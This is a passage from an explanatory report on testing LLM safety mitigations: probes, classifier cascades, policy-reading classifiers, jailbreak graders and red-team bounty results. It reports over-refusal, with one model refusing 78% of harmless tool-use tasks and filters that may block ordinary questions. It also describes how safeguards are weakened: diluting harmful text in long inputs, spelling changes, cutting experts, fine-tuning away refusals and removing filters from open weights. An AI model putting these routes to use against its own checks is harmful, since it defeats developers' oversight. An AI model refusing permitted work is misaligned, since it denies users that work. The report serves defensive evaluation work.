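A second layer is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. To test for this, Cunningham and colleagues compared how pairs of classifiers ranked exchanges from red-teaming. The probe's ranking agreed less with the small external classifier's than two external classifiers' rankings did with each other. Combining the probe with an external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two external classifiers, and it cost less. All of the classifiers had learned from similar data, so the difference probably arises because the probe reads activations while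 the external classifiers read text.

This is good evidence that probes and text classifiers complement each other, although a correlation between scores doesn't directly measure how often both miss the same attack. The researchers also chose the mixing weights using the same data they reported the result on, which tends to make the result look better than it is. The effect is probably small here, since equal weights did nearly as well.

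Sharma and colleagues measured layers together more directly. On a sample of prompts from their red-teaming, 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with only its own safety training. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore caught about three-quarters of the attacks that the other layers had missed. If it had caught, say, 95% of attacks when working alone, the lower rate here would suggest that the layers tended to miss some of the same attacks.

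A simple cascade refuses an exchange only when both the cheap check and the expensive check flag it. If each check catches 95% of harmful exchanges and their errors are independent, the cascade catches only about 90%. But it also refuses fewer harmless exchanges. If the cheap check wrongly flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the expensive check 1%, again independently, the cascade refuses only 0.05% of them.

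The cheap check in a cascade needs very high recall, because the expensive check only sees the exchanges it flags. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their cheap classifier low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. It helps if both checks miss the same harmful exchanges, because the expensive check would have missed those anyway.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

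One company's evidence about its own product is worth checking against another company's. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. These requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble ordinary security work, which in turn resembles ordinary programming.

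They found that a probe's success depends heavily on how it combines its scores across a long prompt. Their long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. Each harmful prompt contained one harmful request hidden in that text. The table compares three kinds of probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given written instructions to act as a classifier.

| Method | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed | Overall weighted error |
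|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the whole prompt | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest value of a running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

Averaging a probe's values over the whole prompt fails because a few dozen suspicious tokens barely change an average over 900,000. Taking the highest value anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution but can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce a high value by accident. The probe the researchers chose processes ten tokens at a time and learns which of them to weight most heavily. It works on long prompts even though they trained it only on short ones. Another probe trained directly on long prompts had similar accuracy but cost 22 times as much to train.

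The running-average method in the table comes from earlier Anthropic research. We can't infer from Google's result how the 2026 Anthropic probe would perform, because the probe uses smoothing during training and reads every layer, which Kramár and colleagues did not try.

They set thresholds using a weighted error that gives the false positive rate on ordinary harmless requests ten times the weight of the miss rate. A single missed attack still counts for more than a single false flag when attacks are rare. If 1 request in 10,000 is an attack, one percentage point of false positives affects about 10,000 times as many requests as one percentage point of misses. With the tenfold weight, one missed attack then counts as about 1,000 times as bad as one false flag.

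Google's cascade lets a request through if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends it to a language model only if the score falls between the two thresholds. The best version sent 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more requests to Flash made the results worse, presumably because the probe was more reliable than Flash on requests with the most extreme scores.

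Another version of the cascade still beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. That corresponds to escalating about 2% of requests under the cost formula, assuming the probe is nearly free and requests are of average length. Escalating 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone.

The exact ranking of these systems is uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap. The tests covered only inputs, so they don't show whether a probe could stop a reply partway through. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. But both companies found that a probe can do most of the screening and that a language model is worth its cost on the doubtful cases.

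### Classifiers that read the rules each time

Trained classifiers still have to learn a policy from labelled examples rather than from its written text, so changing a rule means making new examples and training again.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an alternative, a pair of models that anyone can download. The developer gives the model a written policy along with the content to check, and the model reasons through the policy before reaching a verdict. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy, so a gaming forum could start flagging posts about cheating without collecting any examples. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* estimates that such changes take hours instead of weeks.

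The reasoning also makes these models use more compute, since they have to write out an argument before every verdict. OpenAI uses an internal version called Safety Reasoner, and in some recent launches safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute. That adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else, much closer to the 23.7% added by Anthropic's 2025 system than to the 1% added by its successor. The comparison is loose because Safety Reasoner covers many more kinds of harm, as well as images and video.

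OpenAI also uses a cascade to limit cost. In biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out messages on the subject, and Safety Reasoner reviews only those. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's first stage, which looks for signs of an attack. Recognising a biology question is easier than recognising a dangerous one, so a topic filter should miss fewer dangerous messages, but it also escalates harmless ones such as students' homework questions. In some products Safety Reasoner runs alongside the conversation so that the user doesn't have to wait, though part of a harmful reply may appear before the system steps in.

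The extra compute doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Maginative reports that when OpenAI tested models on several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if every verdict was right, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. Model size may not affect accuracy much either. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares the two versions, which have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, on two public collections of test messages. The smaller one tied on one collection and did slightly better on the other, so a developer may be able to save a good deal by using it.

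Researchers are also trying to make such models faster. *RealGuard* (2026) replaces written reasoning with reasoning inside the model's activations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this cut the delay from 792 milliseconds to 57, with slightly better accuracy on user requests. *Jev-Guard* (2026) checks the actions of AI agents against policies that developers can edit. It matched the accuracy of a fine-tuned model that generates its verdicts as text, and that model's typical delay was 8.8 times as long.

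Accuracy on a fixed set of rules doesn't show that a classifier is following them, though. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* by changing the rules. In one case, a company had kept personal data for 400 days under a rule that required deletion within 90. A classifier correctly flagged the violation, but it still flagged the case when the researchers removed the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one.

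None of the fast classifiers or probes the researchers tested reliably took the rule into account. Some couldn't, because they work from a fixed list of harms and never receive a rule. Another received the rule and identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with a permissive one. Verdicts reached through step-by-step reasoning did follow the rule. The reasoning that makes gpt-oss-safeguard slow may therefore be part of what makes it easy to change. A developer who picks a faster classifier for its editable policies should first reverse a few rules and check that the verdicts reverse too.

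For rules that rarely change, a developer can instead use a slow model to train a faster one. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on labels from a classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4, which was much too large to run affordably on every message. A developer could do the same with a model that reads policies, using it directly while a rule is new and still changing, then training a cheap classifier on its labels once the wording has settled.

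## Does a mitigation still work on a new model version, product or language?

When a developer replaces its model, it has to rebuild some safeguards and can keep others. It has to repeat the refusal training because the old model's refusals are part of its weights. Even with the same training examples, the new model may refuse different requests, so the developer has to check for harmful requests it now answers and harmless ones it now refuses. A more capable model also needs tests that would have revealed little about the old one, such as whether it refuses to write attack code when the old model couldn't write any that worked.

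A linear probe also needs retraining, but the developer can reuse its labelled examples. This involves running them through the new model, recording the activations, fitting the probe again and choosing a new threshold.

An external classifier takes text as input, so it will run with any model. But its error rates may change if a new model produces different text, such as longer replies or more detailed explanations of chemistry. The developer can keep the classifier but should recheck its threshold.

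Account rules in turn depend on the classifier. Suppose a company suspends any account that the classifier flags three times in a month, and a user sends 1,000 harmless messages a month. With a false positive rate of 0.05% and independent errors, the user has about a 1.4% chance of suspension each month. If the new model's replies raise the false positive rate to 0.1%, the chance rises to about 8%. The company would then suspend more than five times as many such users, even though its rule hasn't changed.

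### One external measure on six models

Many companies that build products on a language model can't retrain it, so they can only change what surrounds it. In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) built a safety wrapper for these companies. It searches each request for word patterns that suggest harm or a jailbreak, and adds matching safety guidance to the model's instructions. It also puts text from outside sources between markers and tells the model to treat that text as data, a technique called spotlighting. If a risky request still gets a step-by-step answer, the wrapper replaces it with a refusal.

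The researchers had a language model study the wrapper's failures and propose improvements. They kept a change only if unsafe replies didn't rise on a separate set of prompts, wrongful refusals rose by no more than two percentage points, and at least one of the two fell.

Khan and colleagues developed the first version on Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused 78% of the harmless tool-use tasks in their tests. Both of the changes they kept told the model when not to refuse. GPT-5.3-Codex, however, refused none of the harmless test requests. With the wrapper, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 1.3% to 10.7%, and about half of that increase was already present with the hand-written starting version. Over all the test items, 10 results got worse and 4 got better, which could be chance (p = 0.18). Still, their explanation is plausible that an instruction written to stop one model from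 refusing too much acts as permission for a model that was refusing correctly.

In later rounds they tested each change on both models before accepting it. They then ran one of the resulting versions on six models, using 225 new attack prompts. The table shows the share of those prompts that got an unsafe reply.

| Model | No wrapper | Spotlighting only | Full wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
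| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 11.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 9.8% | 3.6% |

The reported reduction was statistically significant only for MAI Code and Gemma, the two models that gave the most unsafe replies to begin with. This makes sense because a model that already refuses nearly every attack has little room to improve.

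The evidence is weak, though, because each figure comes from a single run and the two significant results are among 18 tests with no correction for multiple testing. If the wrapper did nothing and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 23% chance of two or more significant results. The p-value for Gemma, 0.036, is also higher than expected. A fall from 23 unsafe replies to 8 on the same prompts should give about 0.01 or less, so the test may have counted wrongful refusals as well.

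Spotlighting transferred most consistently. On all six models, it stopped every prompt injection that succeeded without it, although injections accounted for only a small share of the unsafe replies.

The word patterns did much worse. They matched 38.7% of the attacks in plain text but only 0.4% after simple spelling changes, and the models handled the matched attacks no more safely than the others. When nothing matched, the wrapper added a message that it had found no sign of harm and that the model should complete the task. With disguised attacks, the share of harmful tool-use tasks completed was higher with this wrapper than without one, rising from 0% to 16% on Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 12% to 28% on MAI Code. There were only 25 such tasks, so each rise amounts to four tasks. Rewording the message lowered the rates to 0% and 8%, but the models then refused more harmless tasks. A company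 that combines several checks should not treat "nothing found" as evidence that a request is safe.

### Running the same model more cheaply

A mitigation can also weaken when the model's weights stay the same but the operator changes the settings. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which part of each layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and each token is sent to only a few of them. Operators can make the model faster by using fewer experts per token than it was designed for. They usually check that the model still answers test questions correctly, but not that it still refuses harmful requests.

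*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) tested refusals in nine open-weight models. Each model received 472 harmful requests, first with its usual number of experts and then with about two-thirds of them, a setting that earlier research had recommended because it largely preserves accuracy. The table gives five models' attack success rates under a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse. The last column shows the rates with the researchers' remedy, which they applied to the three models that got worse.

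| Model | All usual experts | About two-thirds | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | 65.0% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | 50.2% | 44.3% |
| OLMoE | 24.2% | 33.7% | 25.4% |
| Moonlight-16B | 86.9% | 81.6% | Not applied |
| Qwen3-30B | 10.0% | 5.7% | Not applied |

Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than two points, so an operator who checked only accuracy would have noticed little. But the effect on safety depended on the model and the attack. Moonlight and Qwen3 became safer, and Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change on harmful requests sent without a jailbreak.

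The automated judge also overestimated the rise in harmful replies. Two people who labelled replies without knowing which setting had produced them found a rise of 13.6 points on Qwen1.5-MoE. The judge's figure was 18.4 because it counted many vague or partial answers as harmful. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the two people found a rise of only 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

The paper's most dramatic figure is poor evidence that Qwen3-30B had become more likely to help attackers. When the model used only two of its usual eight experts, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 1.27% to 31.57%. But 67 of the 147 newly flagged replies were mostly repeated text, and a second judge found a rise of only 1.48 points. The model had also largely stopped working, with its score on school mathematics problems falling from 93% to 3%. The smaller increases at the recommended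 setting matter more because an operator might use that setting.

Using fewer experts did most of its damage while the model was processing the prompt and producing its first few tokens, which often determine whether it refuses. The remedy, also called SafeStart, therefore uses all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens, and fewer after that. It kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed when the model handled 8 or 32 requests at once. On 889 new requests, attack success rose by 5.8 to 21.4 points with fewer experts throughout, and by 0.6 to 2.6 points with SafeStart.

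SafeStart can fail when a jailbreak dictates how the reply must begin, because the model may not decide whether to help until after the protected tokens. In one such test on the model Ling-lite, attack success rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 points without it.

All nine models are small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to the largest commercial ones. Not every shortcut weakens refusals, either. A compressed version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet its attack success rate fell by 8.5 points. Operators can't predict the effect from the accuracy loss, so they need to test each setting on each model.

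### Longer inputs

New models often accept longer documents and write longer replies, and a coding product may send whole files with each request. An external classifier carried over from an older product may not have been trained or tested on inputs that long.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 configurations of publicly available classifiers. They placed a short harmful or harmless passage inside neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. Between the shortest and longest inputs, the share of harmful inputs that the classifiers caught (recall) fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the share of harmless inputs they correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points.

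A developer could easily overlook this kind of failure. Nearly all production traffic is harmless, so the flag rate would barely change even if the classifier missed far more attacks. The drop in recall also varied widely between classifiers, from 86% to almost zero for WildGuard but only from 84% to 69% for the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

Chen and colleagues also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful passage to test whether length itself was the problem. Recall fell from 85% to 68%, compared with 76% to 25% with harmless filler. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution, as it did when Google averaged a probe's scores over a very long prompt. In the six classifiers they examined, the share of attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

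An obvious remedy is to split the input into chunks and flag it if any chunk looks harmful. When the researchers did this, choosing the chunk size according to the input's length, the six classifiers' average score on five test sets rose by about 22 points. Two classifiers that already performed well gained almost nothing.

Classifying a long input in chunks takes more computation and gives the classifier more chances to flag harmless text by mistake. An input of 32,768 words contains 64 chunks of 512 words. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it will flag about 6% of harmless inputs of that length. Chunking can also separate a passage from the context that makes it harmful, for example by putting a quantity in one chunk and the name of the poison in another.

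These inputs were mostly artificial, since attackers don't usually hide requests in encyclopedia articles. But the six classifiers also lost recall when the filler was real chats (41 points), computer code (35 points) or Chinese text (33 points), so the problem is clearly not limited to Wikipedia. The exact losses will be different in a real product. Google's best probe worked well on very long prompts, so the problem isn't inevitable.

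### Other languages

When a company launches its product in a new country, the model may refuse harmful requests less reliably in the local language. Naphade and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 models in *AIR-BENCH Live*. They wrote harmful prompts in 335 risk categories and translated them from English into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, giving 2,680 prompts per model. Another language model scored each reply as 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

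The effect was small and varied by model. Two models had perfect scores in every language. Among the other 12, the average score was 0.03 lower for all four languages together than for English alone. Seven of those 12 scored lower, three scored higher and two scored the same.

Comparing the English score with the combined score understates the gap because a quarter of the prompts in the combined score are English. If a model scores E in English and A over all four languages, its average in the other three is (4A − E)/3. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so its average in the other three was about 0.49, a drop of 0.16 compared with the 0.12 in the published table. For the 12 models together, the drop is still only about 0.04.

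Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese are also well represented online, so models have probably been trained on plenty of text in all three. The results are weak evidence of how models behave in languages with much less training text, where refusals could be considerably weaker.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got the two perfect scores. Naphade and colleagues attribute these entirely to filters on the companies' APIs, which blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The filters evidently worked in all four languages, but the scores don't show how the models themselves would have responded. The researchers also didn't measure how many harmless requests the filters block. The blocked prompts included some about advice in heavily regulated industries, a category in which Claude Haiku 4.5, whose responses came from the model rather than a filter, scored only 0.42. A filter strict enough to block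 all of these prompts might also block many ordinary questions about medicine or money.

### When another company runs the product

A mitigation may depend on the model's weights, on the developer's computers or on the developer's relationship with the user. Other companies can change or remove some of these without affecting the rest. The table shows what usually happens to each kind of mitigation, based on how it works.

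| Mitigation | Another company adds instructions | Another company fine-tunes the model | Someone runs downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Remains, but instructions can weaken it | Further training can weaken or undo it | Remains until someone removes it |
| Linear probe | Remains | May need refitting | Disappears unless the operator installs one |
| External classifier | Remains on the developer's API | Remains on the developer's API | Disappears unless the operator installs one |
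| Account rules | Weaker if the developer can't identify individual users | Weaker for the same reason | Disappear |

A company that uses a model through an API normally adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message. If customers complain about refusals, even a well-meaning company has a good reason to tell the model to refuse less, and this may have the same effect as Khan and colleagues' wrapper had on GPT-5.3-Codex. The model's developer can't test every system prompt in advance, but it can test a few typical ones, including some that tell the model to be more helpful.

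Fine-tuning trains the model further on a customer's own examples, which can change what it refuses. A few dozen harmful samples may be enough to undo safety training, to use the Frontier Model Forum's example. Harmless samples might also make the model refuse less if they all reward it for answering. Fine-tuning also changes the model's activations, so a developer that relies on a probe may have to check it on every customer's version. An external classifier avoids this work because one copy can serve all customers, although its threshold may suit some of them badly, such as a company that serves toxicologists.

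Open weights come without any of the mitigations that ran on the developer's computers, including classifiers, fallback, logging and account bans. An honest operator can install replacements, but an attacker has no reason to. The operator also chooses the serving settings and can change them without the developer's knowledge. In vLLM and llama.cpp, two widely used programs for running open models, reducing the number of experts takes a one-line configuration change, according to Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues.

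Removing dangerous material from the training data holds up better than most measures here, because an operator can't switch it off. But someone with the weights can train the model on the missing material, or might include it in the prompt. Developers who release open weights therefore have to consider what the model could do after someone has removed its refusals.

### Testing one version against the next

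A regression test is a set of tests that a developer repeats after a change to see whether anything has got worse. The comparison is fair only if everything else stays the same, including the harmful and harmless prompts, the system prompt, the settings for generating replies and the judge's instructions. The developer should also run each version with its filters on and with them off, because a filter that blocks every test prompt would hide any drop in how often the new model refuses.

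Partway through their work, Khan and colleagues discovered that when a model summarised a document and mentioned an instruction planted in it, their judge often counted this as obeying the instruction. After correcting the judge, they found no cases of GPT-5.3-Codex obeying planted instructions in a new set of tests, with or without the wrapper. Much of the protection the wrapper had seemed to give this model was a judging error. They could no longer compare results from before and after the correction. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the old replies and scoring them again with the new judge.

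Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues made this comparison well by giving both versions of a model the same prompts, so they could see exactly which results changed. On Qwen1.5-MoE under the jailbreak, 101 replies went from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe. The difference, 87 out of 472, is the 18.4-point rise. They then used McNemar's test, which considers only the 115 prompts whose result changed. If both directions were equally likely, chance would almost never produce such an uneven split.

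The seven main models in the study were also run four more times each, with only the order of the prompts changed. The attack success rate still moved by up to 2.75 points, so a smaller difference between two versions may not reflect a real change. A net change of zero can also hide real changes in individual replies. When Qwen1.5-MoE received plain harmful requests, 14 replies became harmful and 14 became safe, while an ordinary rerun changed only 9 results in total. Developers should read the replies that changed as well as compare the totals.

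Fixed prompts also become less useful with age. Naphade and colleagues compared their new English prompts with those of the 2024 benchmark they were replacing, using the same judge. Scores were 0.06 lower on average with the new prompts, and Kimi K2's fell from 0.81 to 0.62. Testing with only the old set would make Kimi K2 look considerably safer than testing with the new one. It is better to keep the old prompts for continuity, add new ones regularly, and run both the old and new versions of the model on the additions.

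The developer still has to decide how large a change should block a release. Khan and colleagues at one point allowed no increase in unsafe replies on either of their two models, and rejected a version of the wrapper because the count on Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from two to three. In a later test on new prompts, the rejected version had the lowest unsafe rate on GPT-5.3-Codex and tied for the lowest on Haiku. With so few failures, a strict rule rejects good changes almost at random, while a looser one could miss a real decline in safety. Testing on more prompts reduces both errors, and takes little time for small models. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues generated and judged 1,416 replies in minutes on one graphics card.

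## How are mitigations tested before release?

Developers also measure how often a new model and its safeguards fail in absolute terms, because the model could be as safe as the previous version and still not be safe enough to release. The easiest way is to send the system a fixed set of harmful prompts and report the attack success rate.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their linear probe with two text classifiers on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, and about 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. They left out exchanges from any red-teamer whose work they had used for training, because a classifier could otherwise score well by recognising attacks it had already seen. A fixed set can't show how a system copes with someone who changes approach after every refusal. If a developer keeps adjusting the safeguards until they pass the same set, the safeguards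 may also work on little beyond that set.

Developers need to test mitigations on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, because a system that refused everything would pass any test made only of harmful prompts. Some harmless prompts are ordinary messages, such as those in WildChat, a public collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. To compare classifiers fairly, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted each one's threshold until it flagged 0.1% of the WildChat conversations.

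Other test sets consist of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how doctors treat nerve agent poisoning. They show how the system would affect specialists such as toxicologists, who may get far more false flags than the average user.

### How a grader decides that a reply is harmful

Nobody can read tens of thousands of replies for every test, so developers usually have an automated grader decide which ones are harmful. The crudest graders search for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count any reply without one as a successful attack, even if it is too vague to help anyone.

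Anthropic uses a stricter method in its red-teaming. A model without safeguards first answers each test question. Language models turn its answers into a rubric, a list of the important pieces of information, then check how many of these are in the reply the attacker gets. The reply counts as harmful if it scores at least half as high as the unguarded model's answer. For example, if the unguarded answer contains 16 of the items, the reply needs at least 8.

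*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) counted a reply as harmful if the model went along with the request even partly, and counted attack code as harmful even if it wouldn't run. An attack could easily succeed by that standard and fail by Anthropic's, so success rates based on the two can't be compared.

Graders also make mistakes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the verdicts of four automated graders with the majority label from three people who had each labelled the same 596 model replies. One grader was a classifier built for HarmBench, the public set of harmful requests that the replies came from. The others were small general-purpose language models with written instructions. The last column of the table, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the attack success rate that each grader would have reported.

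| Grader | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Human labelers judged about 45% of the replies harmful. A developer could therefore have reported a harmful rate anywhere from 3% to 53% for the same replies. Missing harmful replies is the more dangerous error in a safety test because it makes a weak safeguard look strong. Gao didn't refine the instructions for the three language models, and a larger model would probably do better. The HarmBench classifier may also have had an advantage, since its makers designed it for this kind of data.

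Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision to remove false alarms. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 53% × 0.835, or about 44%, which is close to the human figure. The adjustment doesn't correct for low recall, as Gao acknowledges, so the figure from Qwen2.5-7B stays at about 8%.

The correction also goes wrong when attacks rarely succeed, because a grader's precision falls as harmful replies become rarer. It is safer to use the grader's recall r and false positive rate f. If A is the reported rate, then:

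true rate = (A − f) / (r − f)

In Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless replies. If a well-defended model gave harmful replies only 2% of the time, this grader would flag about 17.6% of all its replies. Multiplying that figure by the old precision would give 14.7%, more than seven times the true rate, while the formula gives 2%. But the formula is sensitive to small errors when the flagged share (A) is close to the false positive rate (f). A developer who thought f was 15% would get an estimate of about 3%, so it is best to measure f with human labels on replies from the system under test.

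### Testing with and without mitigations

A low attack success rate can mean that the safeguards are strong or that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. To tell these apart, a developer can also test a helpful-only version of the model with its other mitigations switched off. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should publish the results of both tests.

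The main argument for testing both a model's dangerous abilities and its refusals is that each result affects how to interpret the other. If a model has no dangerous abilities but readily answers dangerous questions, releasing it may do no harm, but the developer learns that its refusals are weak and can fix them before building a more dangerous model. If a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, it may be fit for release through an API but not as open weights, and the developer has to protect the weights from theft. The refusal rate alone wouldn't show that this second model has dangerous abilities.

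Bowen and colleagues surveyed companies' safety reports in early 2025 and singled out OpenAI's report on its o1 model for giving detailed test results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but hadn't reported how well the safeguards worked. Google had reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. The survey is too old to show what these companies publish today.

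The researchers also tested four models from that period. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated each model's dangerous knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier rated unsafe.

GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 but answered only 55% and 45% of the questions correctly. Both tests were needed because the knowledge scores don't show the difference between GPT-4o and o1, nor do the refusal rates show the one between o1 and Gemini.

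With 39 requests, 10% to 15% is four to six replies, too few to rank the three models that usually refused against each other. The implications for release also depend on the limits chosen. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen and colleagues call their limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance arbitrary and describe the exercise as a proof of concept. None of the four models would exceed an accuracy limit of 80%.

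In a more direct experiment with open weights, they trained five Llama 3 models on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. Llama 3.1 70B refused 85% of the requests in a standard harmful set before the training and 6% after it, while its score on the chemistry questions stayed at 64%. For open weights, then, the result without mitigations matters most.

The experiment's results on the 39 open requests are less convincing. Removing the refusals didn't make the models clearly better at answering these requests. Llama 3.2 3B also appeared to refuse 84% of them and answer 18% correctly before the extra training, which adds up to more than 100%. Bowen and colleagues attribute such inconsistencies to their automated grader and trust the multiple-choice scores more.

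Bowen and colleagues argue that testing a model's refusals helps the developer plan for its next model, even if the current model's lack of dangerous abilities is arguably enough to show that it is safe. Making and storing a helpful-only version for these tests could be dangerous, since someone could steal it. The researchers think strict access controls can deal with this risk, and they would let companies give sensitive details to a government body instead of publishing them. Reporting the results should add little risk for companies that already make helpful-only versions for their own tests.

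### Red-teaming by people and by programs

Red-teaming adds an opponent who adapts, which the tests described so far lack. Anthropic recruited outside red-teamers through a bounty programme to test its classifiers. It gave them eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked them to find a single jailbreak that worked on all eight. The top reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

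An automated attack can make thousands of attempts overnight, and a developer can repeat it exactly on the next version. But because no person reads most of the replies, the reliability of the result depends on how accurately the grader scores them.

Schwinn and colleagues ran several automated attacks on four open models. People then labelled 6,642 of the replies, all of which an automated grader had already counted as successful attacks. On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used graders agreed with the people only slightly more often than chance. The sample was much harder than a normal batch, so this result doesn't mean the graders are useless in general. It left out the replies that the first grader had rated safe, most of which were plain refusals that any grader should get right.

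Grading errors matter most for attacks that make many attempts. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and is counted as successful if the grader rates even one reply as harmful. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, an attack that never obtains anything harmful has a 63% chance of a false success after 1,000 attempts and is almost certain to have one after 10,000. Schwinn and colleagues found that much of this attack's apparent success did come from grading errors. They recommend collecting several replies rated harmful for each request instead of just one. Having a person read a sample of the successes would also help.

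Cunningham and colleagues use automated tests for quick feedback during development. They warn that relying on these tests alone can lead to safeguards that only work on the test cases, so they also repeat human red-teaming regularly.

### Red-team results for Constitutional Classifiers

The bounty programme covered all four systems in the earlier cost comparison. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table gives their counts, with exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from them.

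| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 1 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0 |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0 |

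A Poisson interval gives the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count, assuming vulnerabilities are rare and independent. If red-teamers find one vulnerability, the expected number for that much testing could plausibly be anywhere from 0.025 to 5.57. Dividing by 198,000 queries gives 0.1 to 28.1 vulnerabilities per million queries, which covers most of the interval for the original system with separate classifiers.

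Two systems can differ even if their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare them directly. Red-teamers found 14 vulnerabilities in the original and final systems together, and the final system received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries, or 22.2%. If the two were equally strong, each vulnerability would have a 22.2% chance of being in the final system. The chance that at most one of the 14 would be there is:

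0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

A result this good would therefore occur about 15% of the time even if the new design were no better. This evidence is too weak to establish an improvement, mostly because the final system was tested so little. If it had also received 695,000 queries, red-teamers would have found three or four vulnerabilities at the same rate, and the probability would have been between 1% and 3% instead of 15%.

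The evidence is stronger if we pool the three later systems, all of which check the reply together with the request. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original, and the same calculation gives about 4.5%. This is moderate evidence that the change in design helped, although choosing a comparison after seeing the data tends to make the evidence look stronger than it is. We can't tell from these data which of the three systems is strongest.

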